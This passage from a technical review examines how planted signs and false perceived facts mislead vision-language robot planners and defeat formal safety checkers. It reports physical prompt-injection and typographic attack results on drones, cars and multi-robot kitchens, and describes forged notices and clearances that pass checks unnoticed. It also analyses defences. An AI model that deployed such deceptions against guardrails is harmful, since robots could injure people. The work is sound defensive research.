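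The last two rows of the table separate noticing a note, measured by whether the model mentions it, from deferring to it once mentioned. Multiplying the two rates gives almost exactly the overall success rate, which for GPT-4o is 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.269. They nearly have to match, because the model mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. The separate rates are more informative than their product because GPT-4o and Gemini had similar overall rates, but GPT-4o mentioned notes less often and followed them more often when it did. If a later version of GPT-4o mentioned every note and deferred at the same rate, attacks would succeed about 77% of the time.

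"Noticing" here means a keyword search found a reference to the note in the model's explanation. A model might process a note without mentioning it, so the search is only a rough measure of what the model processed.

In most of these trials, the facts needed for a check were still available. For example, a rule that fruit may go only into the blue basket would have rejected a plan to put a banana in the red one. But GPT-4o sometimes accepted the claim in a note that the blue basket was out of service. If a robot stored that claim as a fact and also had a rule against using out-of-service baskets, the guardrail would block the correct action.

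### Drones, a car and a false police vehicle

Burbano and colleagues placed readable signs in scenes that drones and cars had to interpret. They tested two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks: choosing a roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular vehicle from the air, and deciding how a car should proceed. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to prepare the signs.

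| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Vehicle tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign, so its higher figures overstate the signs' effect. In the driving task, the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, so nearly all of its errors can be attributed to the signs.

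The vehicle-tracking result came from a typographic attack. The drone was looking for a particular police department's patrol car. After the researchers put a false marking on a civilian car, the system identified that car as the patrol car. A guardrail would have had no grounds to intervene, because following a car breaks no safety rule and the marking matched the target.

In the landing task, the sign misled the drone about a hazard. Burbano and colleagues ran the task in a flight simulator, where the model chose which of two roofs the drone flew to. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a reassuring sign. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the debris-covered roof had a clear indication of safety, while the clear roof looked empty but had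 no such indication.

The researchers also used a small robotic car with a second vehicle parked in its path, so the correct command was to stop. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

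In its explanation for one of these cases, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, recognised that moving forward could cause a collision, and then advised the car to proceed because of the sign. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this one shows that the correct fact was available. If the software had passed "obstacle ahead" to a separate checker with a rule against driving into obstacles, the checker could have stopped the car.

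### Distance, angle and newer models

Printed text has to be legible to the camera. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks using such text on ten models in simulated streets and buildings, and on six of them with a real ground vehicle. Most attack success rates in simulation were above 70%. In the main navigation test with the real vehicle, success rates ranged from 80% to 98%.

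Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a target word appeared anywhere in the model's output. A reply that repeated the word while rejecting the notice would also count, so some of these figures may be too high. The measure is more convincing for navigation, where the prompt told the model to choose from a short list of movements.

| Condition on the real vehicle | Range of success rates across six models |
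|---|---|
| Sign 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| Sign 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Camera 45° off to the side | 53–82% |
| Camera 60° off to the side | 3–31% |
| At night | 55–97% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Their figures support that up to about 45°, but not at 60°. The weaker result at 60° offers a delivery robot limited protection, since it will often pass within a metre or two of a notice while driving down a corridor and see it from several angles.

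Models that are better at reading images may be easier to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rates in the simulations, between 16% and 35%, and Ling and colleagues suggest that this was because it was poor at reading text in images. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with photographs from smart glasses and found that the larger models were generally more vulnerable. In one task, similar to the wet-floor case, printed text near a staircase was meant to make the model tell the wearer that the way ahead was safe. It succeeded in every trial with Qwen3-VL-235B and in 61.5% of trials with GPT-4o.

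Newer models were not consistently safer or less safe. On the stairs task, the success rate fell from 88.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero for Gemini 3 Flash. On a task about the direction of an exit, it rose from 23.0% to 53.8%. All these models are now dated, and a hospital would need to test its chosen model on the hazards its robots face.

### One sign, several robots

A hospital may run several robots under one planner, and text seen by one robot can then affect another. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini planned for up to three robots. Their software had no text reader, so they inserted the attacker's words directly into the list of things a robot had observed. They describe the results as an upper bound because every word arrived intact, while a real camera would misread or miss some of the text.

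With three of the more persuasive types of text, one robot completed an average of 63% of the steps in a two-step attack that involved breaking objects. The average fell to 15% when the attack needed four steps in the right order. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the drop to the system's design. Text in the observations reached the module that chose the next action, but the module that planned the task kept working toward the original goal. An attacker using signs may therefore cause a single bad action more easily than a long sequence.

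In the two-robot tests, the language model received both robots' observations in one request and returned an action for each robot. When the researchers put the attacker's text only in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When they put it only in the second robot's observations, the first robot never carried out any. The model wrote the actions in order, so the text seemed to influence only the robots whose actions came later. With three robots, text given to the first affected each of the others in three of five runs. Using a separate request for each robot reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it.

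These samples are small, but in three of the five runs where only the first robot received the text, the team finished its assigned work and also did what the attacker wanted. A monitor that checked only whether the delivery had arrived would have reported those runs as successes.

One type of text falsely reported a fault at the place where the robot was meant to deliver food, without giving it a harmful task. The robot finished the delivery in seven of ten runs without the attack and in none of ten with it. In nine of the ten attacked runs, it also failed to carry out the alternative the text suggested, and it usually ran out of time. In a hospital, a false notice that the pharmacy is closed could stop a medicine delivery while every safety check still passed, because an idle robot doesn't violate any prohibition.

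### What the defences cost

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences on the sorting task. The first added a warning to the prompt, telling the model to ignore text in the scene. The second asked the same model, in a separate request, whether the proposed plan followed the original command. The third used a text detector to find writing in the photograph and cover it with a plain colour before the model received it.

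| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| All text masked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning almost eliminated successful attacks on Gemini but was less reliable for GPT-4o, which still followed two of the notes every time when the command stated the full rule. The second check requires another call to the model, which views the same photograph with the note still in it. The check failed mostly on notes that claimed authority or invoked safety, which had also worked well against the original planner.

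Masking prevented all the attacks in 5,400 trials. It also left performance with the harmless note unchanged, but sorting fruit does not require reading, so this test could not show masking's main drawback. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that masking could impair tasks that depend on shelf or medicine labels. It could also hide hazard warnings from the hospital robot, for which a genuine "wet floor" sign may be the best evidence of a thin film of water.

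An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that the robot misses 5% of wet floors when it can read signs and 20% when the software masks them. Suppose also that a forged "dry floor" notice always fools a robot that reads signs. If a fraction q of wet floors have such a notice, the robot that reads signs misses

0.05(1 − q) + q

of all wet floors. This exceeds 20% only when q is above about 0.16, so masking reduces the number of missed floors only if someone forges a notice at more than roughly one wet floor in six. A hospital worried about a targeted attack may still prefer masking, because an attacker will choose the occasion on which a false notice does most harm. But the robot would then drive onto more wet floors on ordinary days.

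Li and colleagues tried to keep useful signs by masking only suspicious text. Their software detects writing, asks a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the pieces with high scores. On the stairs task, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 15.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 61.5% to 11.5% for GPT-4o. They describe these tests as preliminary and note that their attack texts were fairly explicit. A false "floor dry" notice contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions could easily miss it.

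Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested helpful and misleading signs together. In one of their examples, the same sign telling a car to turn right can lead it around a roadblock or off a cliff. They found that six existing defences severely reduced the models' use of helpful signs. Their own system separates describing a scene from deciding what to do, and assesses how reliable each visual cue is. It preserved the effect of more than 95% of helpful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

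That is a much better balance than masking everything, but the underlying difficulty remains. Chang and colleagues define a sign as helpful if following it leads to a plan that meets the safety requirements. To apply that definition, a robot needs information about the roadblock or the cliff from another source. If the camera can see the water in corridor C, the robot can reject a false "dry floor" notice, but it also has less need of a sign. The robot needs the sign most when the water is invisible, which is also when it has the least information for checking the sign.

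A robot could instead accept instructions only from signs it can authenticate. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only with a closed, well-defined group of trusted people, which rules out public streets and disaster zones. A hospital is less closed than a household but more closed than a street. It could give its cleaners wet-floor signs with a code that robots can verify, but the robots would then ignore a handwritten warning from a visitor who had just spilled a drink.

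### What happens when a guardrail is running

None of the experiments by Samarakoon, Burbano, Ling, Nagaraja, Li, Chang and their colleagues used a formal guardrail such as RoboGuard or SafeTap. Nagaraja and colleagues explicitly assumed that their robots had no runtime safety filter. RoboGuard's published tests used malicious prompts but did not alter the scene. The test of AuthGuard-R comes closest to combining a guardrail with an altered scene, but that system checks authorisation and leaves hazards to a separate check. There is therefore very little direct evidence about how a temporal-logic guardrail performs when someone plants false text in the scene.

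This gap matches a wider pattern in which researchers have spent far more effort on checking actions than on protecting the facts those checks use. Of the 61 defence studies that Liu and colleagues collected, 46 covered the point at which a plan becomes an executable action, and only 8 covered the integrity of the world state. Only 4 of the 58 attack studies targeted that state directly, though these counts do not measure how often attacks occur. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfectly implemented plan verifier can create a "predictive safety illusion" if someone has forged the state it reads.

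Judging from the experiments, two constraints should have helped even if the planner followed the text. A guardrail with a reliable distance sensor should have stopped the robotic car, because the parked vehicle was still there and the sign could not change its measured distance. A rule against breaking objects should have blocked much of the damage in the simulated kitchen.

In the landing task, by contrast, the sign could have affected the guardrail as well as the planner's choice. Suppose the drone had a rule never to land on an obstructed roof, and the same vision-language model supplied the truth value of obstructed(roof). The reassuring sign could then have changed that value to false, and the guardrail would have found the rule satisfied and allowed the drone to land in the debris.

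## Which false facts break which rules

Some false facts, such as an invented puddle, only make the robot more cautious, so the safety guarantee still holds. Others, such as a missed puddle, let a dangerous plan pass. Whether an error is dangerous depends on whether the proposition is wrongly marked true or wrongly marked false, and on how the rule uses it. A designer can identify the dangerous errors from the formula before the robot moves.

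### Missing and extra propositions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out mathematical rules for safe driving, lists four kinds of sensing error. A car's sensing system may miss an object, report a "ghost" object that does not exist, misjudge an object's position or speed, or detect an object but mistake its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. The hospital robot can make the same four errors about hazards. It also relies on permissions, such as the clearance to enter the pharmacy, and can register one that it does not have.

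The checker receives only sets of atomic propositions, so every error in the report is either a missing true proposition or an extra false one. If the water is in corridor C but the map puts it in corridor D, wet(C) is missing and wet(D) is extra. If the detector labels the water as a floor mat, wet(C) is missing and mat(C) is extra.

A small measurement error can have the same effect. In an example from the driving paper, a car travels at 30 metres per second and a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking firmly at once if the vehicle is in the same lane, but not if it is at the roadside. A position error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases. In the hospital, an error of half a metre could place a puddle in the junction when it is in corridor C.

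### Polarity

To find out which errors matter, a designer first rewrites the rule so that "not" appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. An implication p → q becomes ¬p ∨ q, where ∨ means "or". "Not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not eventually φ" becomes "always not φ". "Until" has a matching operator called "release", which does the same job for it. The corridor C part of R1 (stay out of wet regions) and the whole of R2 (enter the pharmacy only if it is cleared) become:

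G [ ¬wet(C) ∨ ¬in(C) ]

G [ ¬in(P) ∨ clear(P) ]

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard definition of polarity, in which an occurrence of a proposition is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative otherwise. After the rewriting, an occurrence is negative if it has ¬ in front of it and positive if it doesn't. So wet(C), in(C) and in(P) are negative in these rules, and clear(P) is positive.

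Now compare the true trace with the perceived trace. Suppose that two conditions hold at every step:

- Perception misses no true proposition that occurs negatively in the formula.
- Perception invents no proposition that occurs positively in it.

Then if the perceived trace satisfies the formula, so does the true trace.

The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula. If ¬wet(C) holds on the perceived trace, perception has not reported water in C. Since perception misses no water, ¬wet(C) also holds on the true trace. If clear(P) holds on the perceived trace, it also holds on the true one because perception reports no false clearances. The larger parts combine these using only "and", "or" and the temporal operators. A formula built this way never becomes false when one of its components becomes true at more steps, so if the whole formula holds on the perceived trace, it also holds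 on the true one.

Moreau (2024), in *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL*, states the underlying fact for formulas without any negation. If such a formula holds on one trace, it also holds on any trace of the same length whose sets each include the corresponding set of the first. Replacing ¬wet(C) with a new proposition dry(C) turns a rule like R1 into a negation-free formula. Moreau works with finite traces, but the argument does not depend on their length. *A Sahlqvist-style Correspondence Theorem for Linear-time Temporal Logic* (2022) contains a similar lemma for positive formulas, with a corollary for negative ones.

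The polarity test is cautious, because a formula can contain a proposition in both polarities and still be safe in one direction, as the trivial formula G(p ∨ ¬p) is. A designer can usually rewrite such a formula to remove the mixed polarity, but Moreau proves that some formulas that are safe in one direction have no negation-free equivalent. For those, a program can test the rule's automaton instead, which is fast relative to the automaton's size if the automaton is deterministic.

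### R1 and R2 fail in opposite directions

For R1, the result can be proved directly. Suppose the perceived hazards include all the true ones and the robot's reported position is correct. If the robot is in a wet region at some step, the perceived trace also places it in a wet region at that step, so the perceived trace breaks R1 too. Therefore, if the perceived trace satisfies R1, the true trace does as well. This holds even if the perceived hazards include puddles that don't exist.

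The opposite kind of error breaks R2. A false clearance lets the robot into the pharmacy, whereas a missed clearance leaves it waiting outside when it could have entered. For R2 to carry over to the true trace, every reported clearance must be genuine and the robot must never be in the pharmacy without knowing it.

| Error | Change in the propositions | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in C missed | wet(C) missing | Can pass when broken | Not affected |
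| Water in D invented | wet(D) extra | Still reliable | Not affected |
| Water in C relabelled as a mat | wet(C) missing, mat(C) extra | Can pass when broken | Not affected |
| Water in C moved to D | wet(C) missing, wet(D) extra | Can pass when broken | Not affected |
| Clearance invented | clear(P) extra | Not affected | Can pass when broken |
| Clearance missed | clear(P) missing | Not affected | Still reliable |
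| Robot in P reported in D | in(P) missing, in(D) extra | Can pass when broken | Can pass when broken |

A designer can use this table to tune the hospital's detectors. When the evidence is uncertain, the water detector should report water and the clearance system should withhold clearance. A single setting that made all the robot's detectors more sensitive would help prevent violations of R1 but make violations of R2 more likely.

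A missed puddle can break R1 only while the robot is in the same region. But the robot usually checks a plan before it sets off, so the report has to be correct when the robot arrives. Water spilled after the check counts as a missed hazard even if the camera made no mistake.

Once the delivery is included, in(P) has to be exactly right, because R1 and R2 use it negatively while the delivery formula, F in(P), uses it positively. If perception wrongly places the robot in the pharmacy, the robot may record a delivery that never happened. If perception wrongly places it elsewhere, the robot may be in the pharmacy without clearance.

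A missed hazard also produces what Gurfinkel and Chechik call a vacuous pass. For example, a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement holds in any system that never makes a request. They cite IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. A warning about vacuous passes would be much less useful on the hospital robot, because R1 passes vacuously on every trip along dry floors, which is most trips, and the checker cannot distinguish those from trips on which the camera missed the water.

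### When neither direction is safe

Suppose the pharmacy has a counter, and the robot's charger stands in a narrow space S behind it, which has its own door. The hospital adds two rules about the proposition attended, meaning that a member of staff is behind the counter. The robot may enter the pharmacy only when someone is there to receive the medicines, and it must keep out of the space behind the counter while a person is standing in it:

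G [ in(P) → attended ]

G [ attended → ¬in(S) ]

The proposition appears as positive in the entry rule and negative in the keep-away rule. If the camera misses the staff member, the robot may drive into the space where that person is standing. If it mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the robot may take the medicines into an unattended pharmacy. Adjusting the detector's sensitivity cannot make both errors harmless.

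The hospital could replace "attended" with two separate reports, "surely attended" and "possibly attended". The robot would enter P only if the counter is reported as surely attended, for example because someone has just scanned a badge there, and would enter S only if it is not reported as possibly attended. These two rules imply the true ones, provided that "surely" is never reported when the counter is empty and "possibly" is always reported when it is occupied. When the robot is unsure, it stays out of both places, so this protection adds waiting time.

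Measured quantities raise the same difficulty. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, speed up safety calculations by assuming that some states are always safer than others, for example that a car is safer when it is farther from an obstacle. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, because a car that is slightly closer may see the obstacle better. Their other example is a water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. The tank can run dry if the level reading is too high and overflow if it is too low.

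*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) shows how such an error can make a correct controller break its rule. The controller must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C, and it always does when its thermometer is accurate. But the thermometer may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. If it shows 29 when the pool is at 32, the controller may heat the water by 11 degrees to bring it to 40, and the pool reaches 43 instead.

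Their method tracks pairs of true and perceived states. The controller chooses its action using the perceived state, while the safety condition applies to the true one. An automatic procedure then rewrites the controller so that it takes only actions that are safe for every true state consistent with the reading. At a reading of 29, the pool could be anywhere from 26 to 32 degrees, so the controller must heat it by at least 4 degrees and at most 8. With an error of up to e degrees, the range of safe choices is 10 − 2e degrees wide. Once e exceeds 5, no amount of heating or cooling is safe for every possible temperature. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the developer then install a better sensor or relax the rule.

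### Harm from hazards that do not exist

Invented hazards cannot make R1 pass wrongly, but they can still cause harm, most simply by blocking a task. If perception falsely reports water in both corridors, the medicines stay on the ward.

An invented hazard can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the robot is halfway along corridor C when perception reports water there. The perceived trace already breaks R1, and no action can undo that. A shield built from R1 would have to prevent this in advance. If water could appear anywhere at any moment, the shield would have to keep the robot out of both corridors and the pharmacy forever. To make the shield useful, the designer would have to assume that water never appears in a region while the robot is there. A false report of water under the robot violates that assumption, so the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

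Separate rules can also conflict. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* describes a car where two routes of different shapes overlap. The car's safe response to one neighbouring vehicle is to continue straight along one route, but its safe response to a second vehicle is to follow the centre of the other route, and it cannot do both. The paper removes this conflict by turning every response into a limit on how the car moves along its own route. Without such a safeguard, a ghost vehicle could make the rules conflict when the real traffic would not.

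Rules that require an action can also cause harm when a false fact triggers them. One example is "always, if a person is ahead, the robot is stopped", or G [ ahead → stopped ]. The proposition ahead is negative, so inventing a person cannot make the rule pass wrongly. But if a porter is pushing a bed close behind the robot, stopping abruptly for the invented person may cause a collision. The driving paper raises the same concern about a car that brakes hard at high speed for an obstacle that is not there while another car is following it. The formula holds on the true trace, but it does not rule out these collisions because it does not mention the bed or the car behind. A rule against stopping suddenly in front of a bed would cover the collision with the bed, but an invented person would then put the two rules in conflict.

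### A constraint that disappears with a label

R1 is a fixed rule, but in some systems, including RoboGuard, a constraint exists only if perception supplies the right label. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a robot arm. The system, called a semantic safety filter, prevents collisions and enforces common-sense rules, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop.

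The system first builds a three-dimensional map from about 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements. It separates the objects in the map and uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to give each one the closest label from a fixed list. GPT-4o then takes the labels and the name of the object the arm is holding and decides which combinations are unsafe. If the arm is holding a cup of water and the map contains a laptop, GPT-4o should return the pair (laptop, above).

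A program converts this pair into a control barrier function. It fits a smooth, rounded shape g around the measured points of the laptop and extends the shape upwards beyond the arm's reach. For a gripper position x, the function h(x) = g(x) − 1 is negative inside this shape and non-negative outside it. The filter runs 45 times a second and finds the command closest to each motion command that satisfies this constraint and the others.

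The semantic filter worked well on a physical arm. With a cup of water near a laptop and some books, the arm broke a constraint in 41.9% of time steps when it used a filter that covered only collisions and the arm's own limits. With the semantic filter, there were no violations, either in this setup or in the filter's 40 remotely controlled test runs. However, Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of constraints that the system had generated, so violations of any constraint it failed to generate would not have been counted.

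The researchers tested the generation step separately, on a benchmark with more than 50 constraints. When prompted about one pair at a time, GPT-4o found 99% of the required constraints, and 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. That balance of errors is sensible for prohibitions, because an unnecessary constraint only restricts the arm, while a missing one leaves the laptop unprotected. When prompted for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found only 78% of them, and 29% of those it produced were correct. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so performance with unfamiliar objects could be lower.

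Suppose the system labels the laptop as a tray. Carrying water over a tray is harmless, so GPT-4o does not return (laptop, above) and the program never creates h. The filter's proof that the arm stays in its safe set still holds, but the set now includes the space above the laptop. The arm will still avoid hitting the laptop, because the collision constraint uses the object's measured shape, not its label.

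A wrong label is harmless if it triggers the same constraint. In the tests, the filter also protected books from water, so it could still keep the cup away from a laptop mistaken for a book. An attacker would need the system to assign a label with weaker constraints. A typographic attack, such as printing a false name on the laptop's lid, might achieve this, though Brunke and colleagues did not test misleading text.

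### An attacker who edits observations

The errors described so far could all be accidental, but an attacker can choose when to introduce them. Control theorists have studied this problem using a supervisor, a component that observes a sequence of events and decides which to allow next. Like a shield, a supervisor can come with a proof that the system will never reach certain critical states, such as a collision.

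In *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2020) place an attacker between the sensors and a supervisor of this kind. The attacker knows exactly how the system and the supervisor work, and controls some of the event reports, so it can delete real ones or insert false ones. To stay hidden, it must ensure that the supervisor receives only sequences that could have occurred in normal operation.

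In a small worked example, the supervisor keeps the system out of a critical state as long as the reports it receives are true. The attacker controls only the reports of an event called b. After a real event a, the attacker inserts a single false report of b. The supervisor updates its state as if b had occurred and permits a move it would otherwise have blocked, so the system can enter the critical state. The supervisor detects nothing unusual because b often does follow a.

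Deleting a real b at the same point is riskier for the attacker. If the system next produces another a, the supervisor can detect the attack, because another a is impossible unless b has happened. Checking reports against each other can therefore catch some deceptions, but not a false report that fits the normal pattern. In the hospital, staff clear the pharmacy every day, so a single forged clearance would look ordinary.

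Meira-Góes and colleagues also give algorithms that find every hidden attack of a given type, or show that none exists. The algorithms model the situation as a game and track both the system's actual state and the supervisor's estimate of it. A hidden attack exists if the attacker can reach a point where the system may be in a critical state while the supervisor has received nothing abnormal. A designer could run the analysis with different sets of compromised reports to find which sensors most need protection. Polarity gives a quicker answer from the formula alone, but it doesn't account for the supervisor's memory or the attacker's need to stay hidden.

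The model assumes a powerful attacker. Someone who tapes a notice to a wall cannot edit messages between a sensor and a supervisor, and may not know how the robot's software works. If the analysis finds no attack, a weaker attacker who can affect only the same reports will not find one either, but a person with a printed sign may be unable to carry out an attack that the analysis does find. The 2020 paper left the design of resistant supervisors to future work. *Synthesis of Supervisors Robust Against Sensor Deception Attacks* (Meira-Góes, Lafortune and Marchand, 2020) later presented a method for building them.

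### Letting text add constraints but never remove them

The polarity result suggests that scene text should be allowed to add a constraint but never to remove one or grant a permission. A "wet floor" sign closes corridor C even if the camera detects no water. A "floor dry" notice has no effect, and neither does a notice that staff have cleared the pharmacy, because clearance has to come from another source, such as the hospital's computer system.

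Let H be the set of hazards that the robot finds without reading text, and T the set that it takes from text. The checker uses H ∪ T. Since R1 uses hazards only negatively, any plan that satisfies it with H ∪ T also satisfies it with H alone. So an attacker cannot write a notice that gets a plan past the check if the robot would have rejected that plan without reading any text.

This policy is better than masking all text if the aim is to avoid missing wet floors. Take again the invented figures of a robot that misses 5% of wet floors when it can read signs and 20% when it cannot. Suppose an attacker puts a false "dry" notice at a fraction q of wet floors and takes away any genuine warning there. A robot that follows the policy misses

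0.05(1 − q) + 0.2q

of all wet floors, which never exceeds 20%. At q = 0.16, it misses about 7%, while a robot that masks text and one that believes every sign each miss about 20%.

Under the policy, false text cannot make the check more lenient than it would be with no text. The policy does not make H complete, however. If the camera misses the water and nobody has put up a sign, the robot still drives through it.

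The robot may not overrule a wet-floor sign merely because another notice says the floor is dry. This blocks more deliveries, because cleaners sometimes leave signs standing after the floor has dried. If each corridor has an outdated sign on 10% of trips, independently of the other, the robot has to take the longer corridor on 9% of trips and has no route at all on 1%. An attacker could block every trip by putting a paper sign in each corridor. A hospital could let cleaners confirm that a floor is dry with a badge or an entry in the computer system, since those sources are not scene text, but it would then have to protect them as carefully as it protects clearances.

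When a proposition appears with both polarities, believing it can restrict the robot under one rule and permit an action under another. A notice reading "staff at the counter" would keep the robot out of the space behind the counter, but it would also let the robot enter the pharmacy. Splitting the proposition solves this, because text can then be allowed to establish that someone is *possibly* there, which is enough for the restriction, but never that someone is *surely* there, which the permission requires.

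The policy also works only if the software can keep text separate from everything else it perceives. A typographic attack on the laptop bypasses any text reader and removes the constraint from H itself. To prevent this, the robot could identify objects from images with the writing masked, and use a separate reader only to add hazards. But this brings back the drawback of masking for objects such as medicine bottles. Door signs are even harder to handle, because a false name adds constraints to one room while removing them from another.

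If a language model writes the rules, as in RoboGuard, adding a line of text to the map could lead the model to omit a ban it would otherwise have written. The polarity result does not rule this out, because it compares traces under a fixed formula. A designer could have the model write one formula from the map without scene text and another from the full map, then require the plan to satisfy both. Scene text could then only make the combined formula stricter. However, the two formulas might contradict each other, and a false warning could still trigger a rule that requires a harmful action.

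Finally, an attacker can use an added constraint to steer the robot. Suppose the robot normally takes corridor C, which is dry and shorter than corridor D, where there is a film of water that the camera may miss. If someone puts a false "wet floor" sign in C, the robot turns to D, and if the camera misses the water there, the check allows the trip. The sign raises the probability that the robot drives into water from zero to the rate at which its camera misses water in D. It does this without making the check more lenient, since the robot could have chosen D without the sign.

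## Guarantees that allow for a rate of perception errors

The false sign in corridor C is dangerous only because the camera sometimes misses water in corridor D. Some researchers include such a miss rate in the guarantee. They prove that the robot stays safe with at least a stated probability, or that its labels are correct in at least a stated share of cases, without requiring perception to report every hazard. This approach suits ordinary errors, which can be counted in testing. It is less suited to attacks, because a system with a low error rate over many trips can still be certain to fail on one of them.

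### Propositions with a confidence level

The propositions of Kantaros and colleagues, which depend on the map's probabilities, already contain a confidence level. The exact test combines the uncertainty about each object's position xᵢ with the probability dᵢ(c) that the object belongs to class c. With the robot at position p, the proposition near(c) is true when

maxᵢ [ P(‖p − xᵢ‖ ≤ r) · dᵢ(c) ] ≥ 1 − δ

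If the map gives a probability of 0.8 that an object is within distance r and 0.9 that it is a person, the product is 0.72. The proposition near(person) is then true for δ = 0.3 and false for δ = 0.2. Each proposition has its own δ, so a user can demand more confidence for one requirement than for another. The planner can also send the robot to take a closer look, because it can predict how much new measurements will narrow down an object's position.

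Hazards require a different δ. In the mission to reach a person without hitting a pole, the formula contains ¬near(pole). With δ = 0.05, near(pole) is true only when the map gives a probability of at least 95%, so the robot may approach a pole that is 90% likely to be there. To limit that probability to 5%, the user has to set δ to 0.95. The limit also applies to each object separately. If ten possible puddles each have a 4% chance of being real and in the way, each is under a 5% limit, but the chance that at least one is there is about 34% if they are independent.

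These calculations assume that the map's probabilities are accurate. Kantaros and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how noisy the sensors are and can supply an initial map with the number of objects and their possible classes. But a neural network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dry floor" may be right much less than 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the true one, a share called the coverage. A designer first collects labelled examples, called calibration data, and scores how badly the perception system did on each, for instance as one minus the probability it gave the true label. With 99 examples and a coverage target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For each new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

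If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. The argument works for any detector, though a poor one produces large sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning the new case must not differ systematically from the calibration cases.

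In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simulated outdoor robot that had to stay 4 metres from people but only half a metre from trees. They treated each environment as one example and scored it by the worst labelling error at any point on the map, at any time, along any path. They approximated this with ten paths in each of 50 environments. The robot kept the widest clearance required by any label in each set of possible labels. When trees partly hid a person, the most likely label was "tree", but the set also contained "person", so the robot stayed 4 metres away.

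| Planner, with a 90% target where it applies | All label sets correct throughout the trip | Missions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | 10.17% | 65.57% |
| Label sets taken directly from the map's probabilities | 41.67% | 76.67% |
| Conformal label sets | 90.16% | 96.72% |

The middle row shows how much trusting the map's probabilities worsens the results. In the last row, the mission success rate is higher than the rate at which all the sets were correct, because a wrong set causes harm only if the robot goes near the object.

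This guarantee covers a whole trip, but only in environments like those used for calibration. When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the number and positions of the trees and the time of day, coverage fell to 80.33%. The guarantee also excludes sensor failures. If the sensor returns no measurement for a cell in range, the planner counts that cell as free space.

### CORE: rules inferred from the camera image

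Conformal maps still require a list of objects and clearances. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system from several of RoboGuard's designers. CORE starts with only general safety guidance and no map, and infers its rules while the robot drives.

A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, receives the camera image and lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators. ON(floor) marks a surface, NEAR(desk) marks an object the robot could hit, AROUND(wet_floor_sign) marks the area surrounding a warning, and BETWEEN(cone) marks the gap between objects that form a barrier. A segmentation model then finds the relevant pixels, and the software removes the unsafe regions from the safe ones. A depth camera projects the result onto a floor grid of 20-centimetre cells.

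The software counts the safe and unsafe points that fall in each cell and treats the cell as safe if at least half of them are safe. It defines h(x) as the distance to the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. A control barrier function keeps the robot where h is non-negative.

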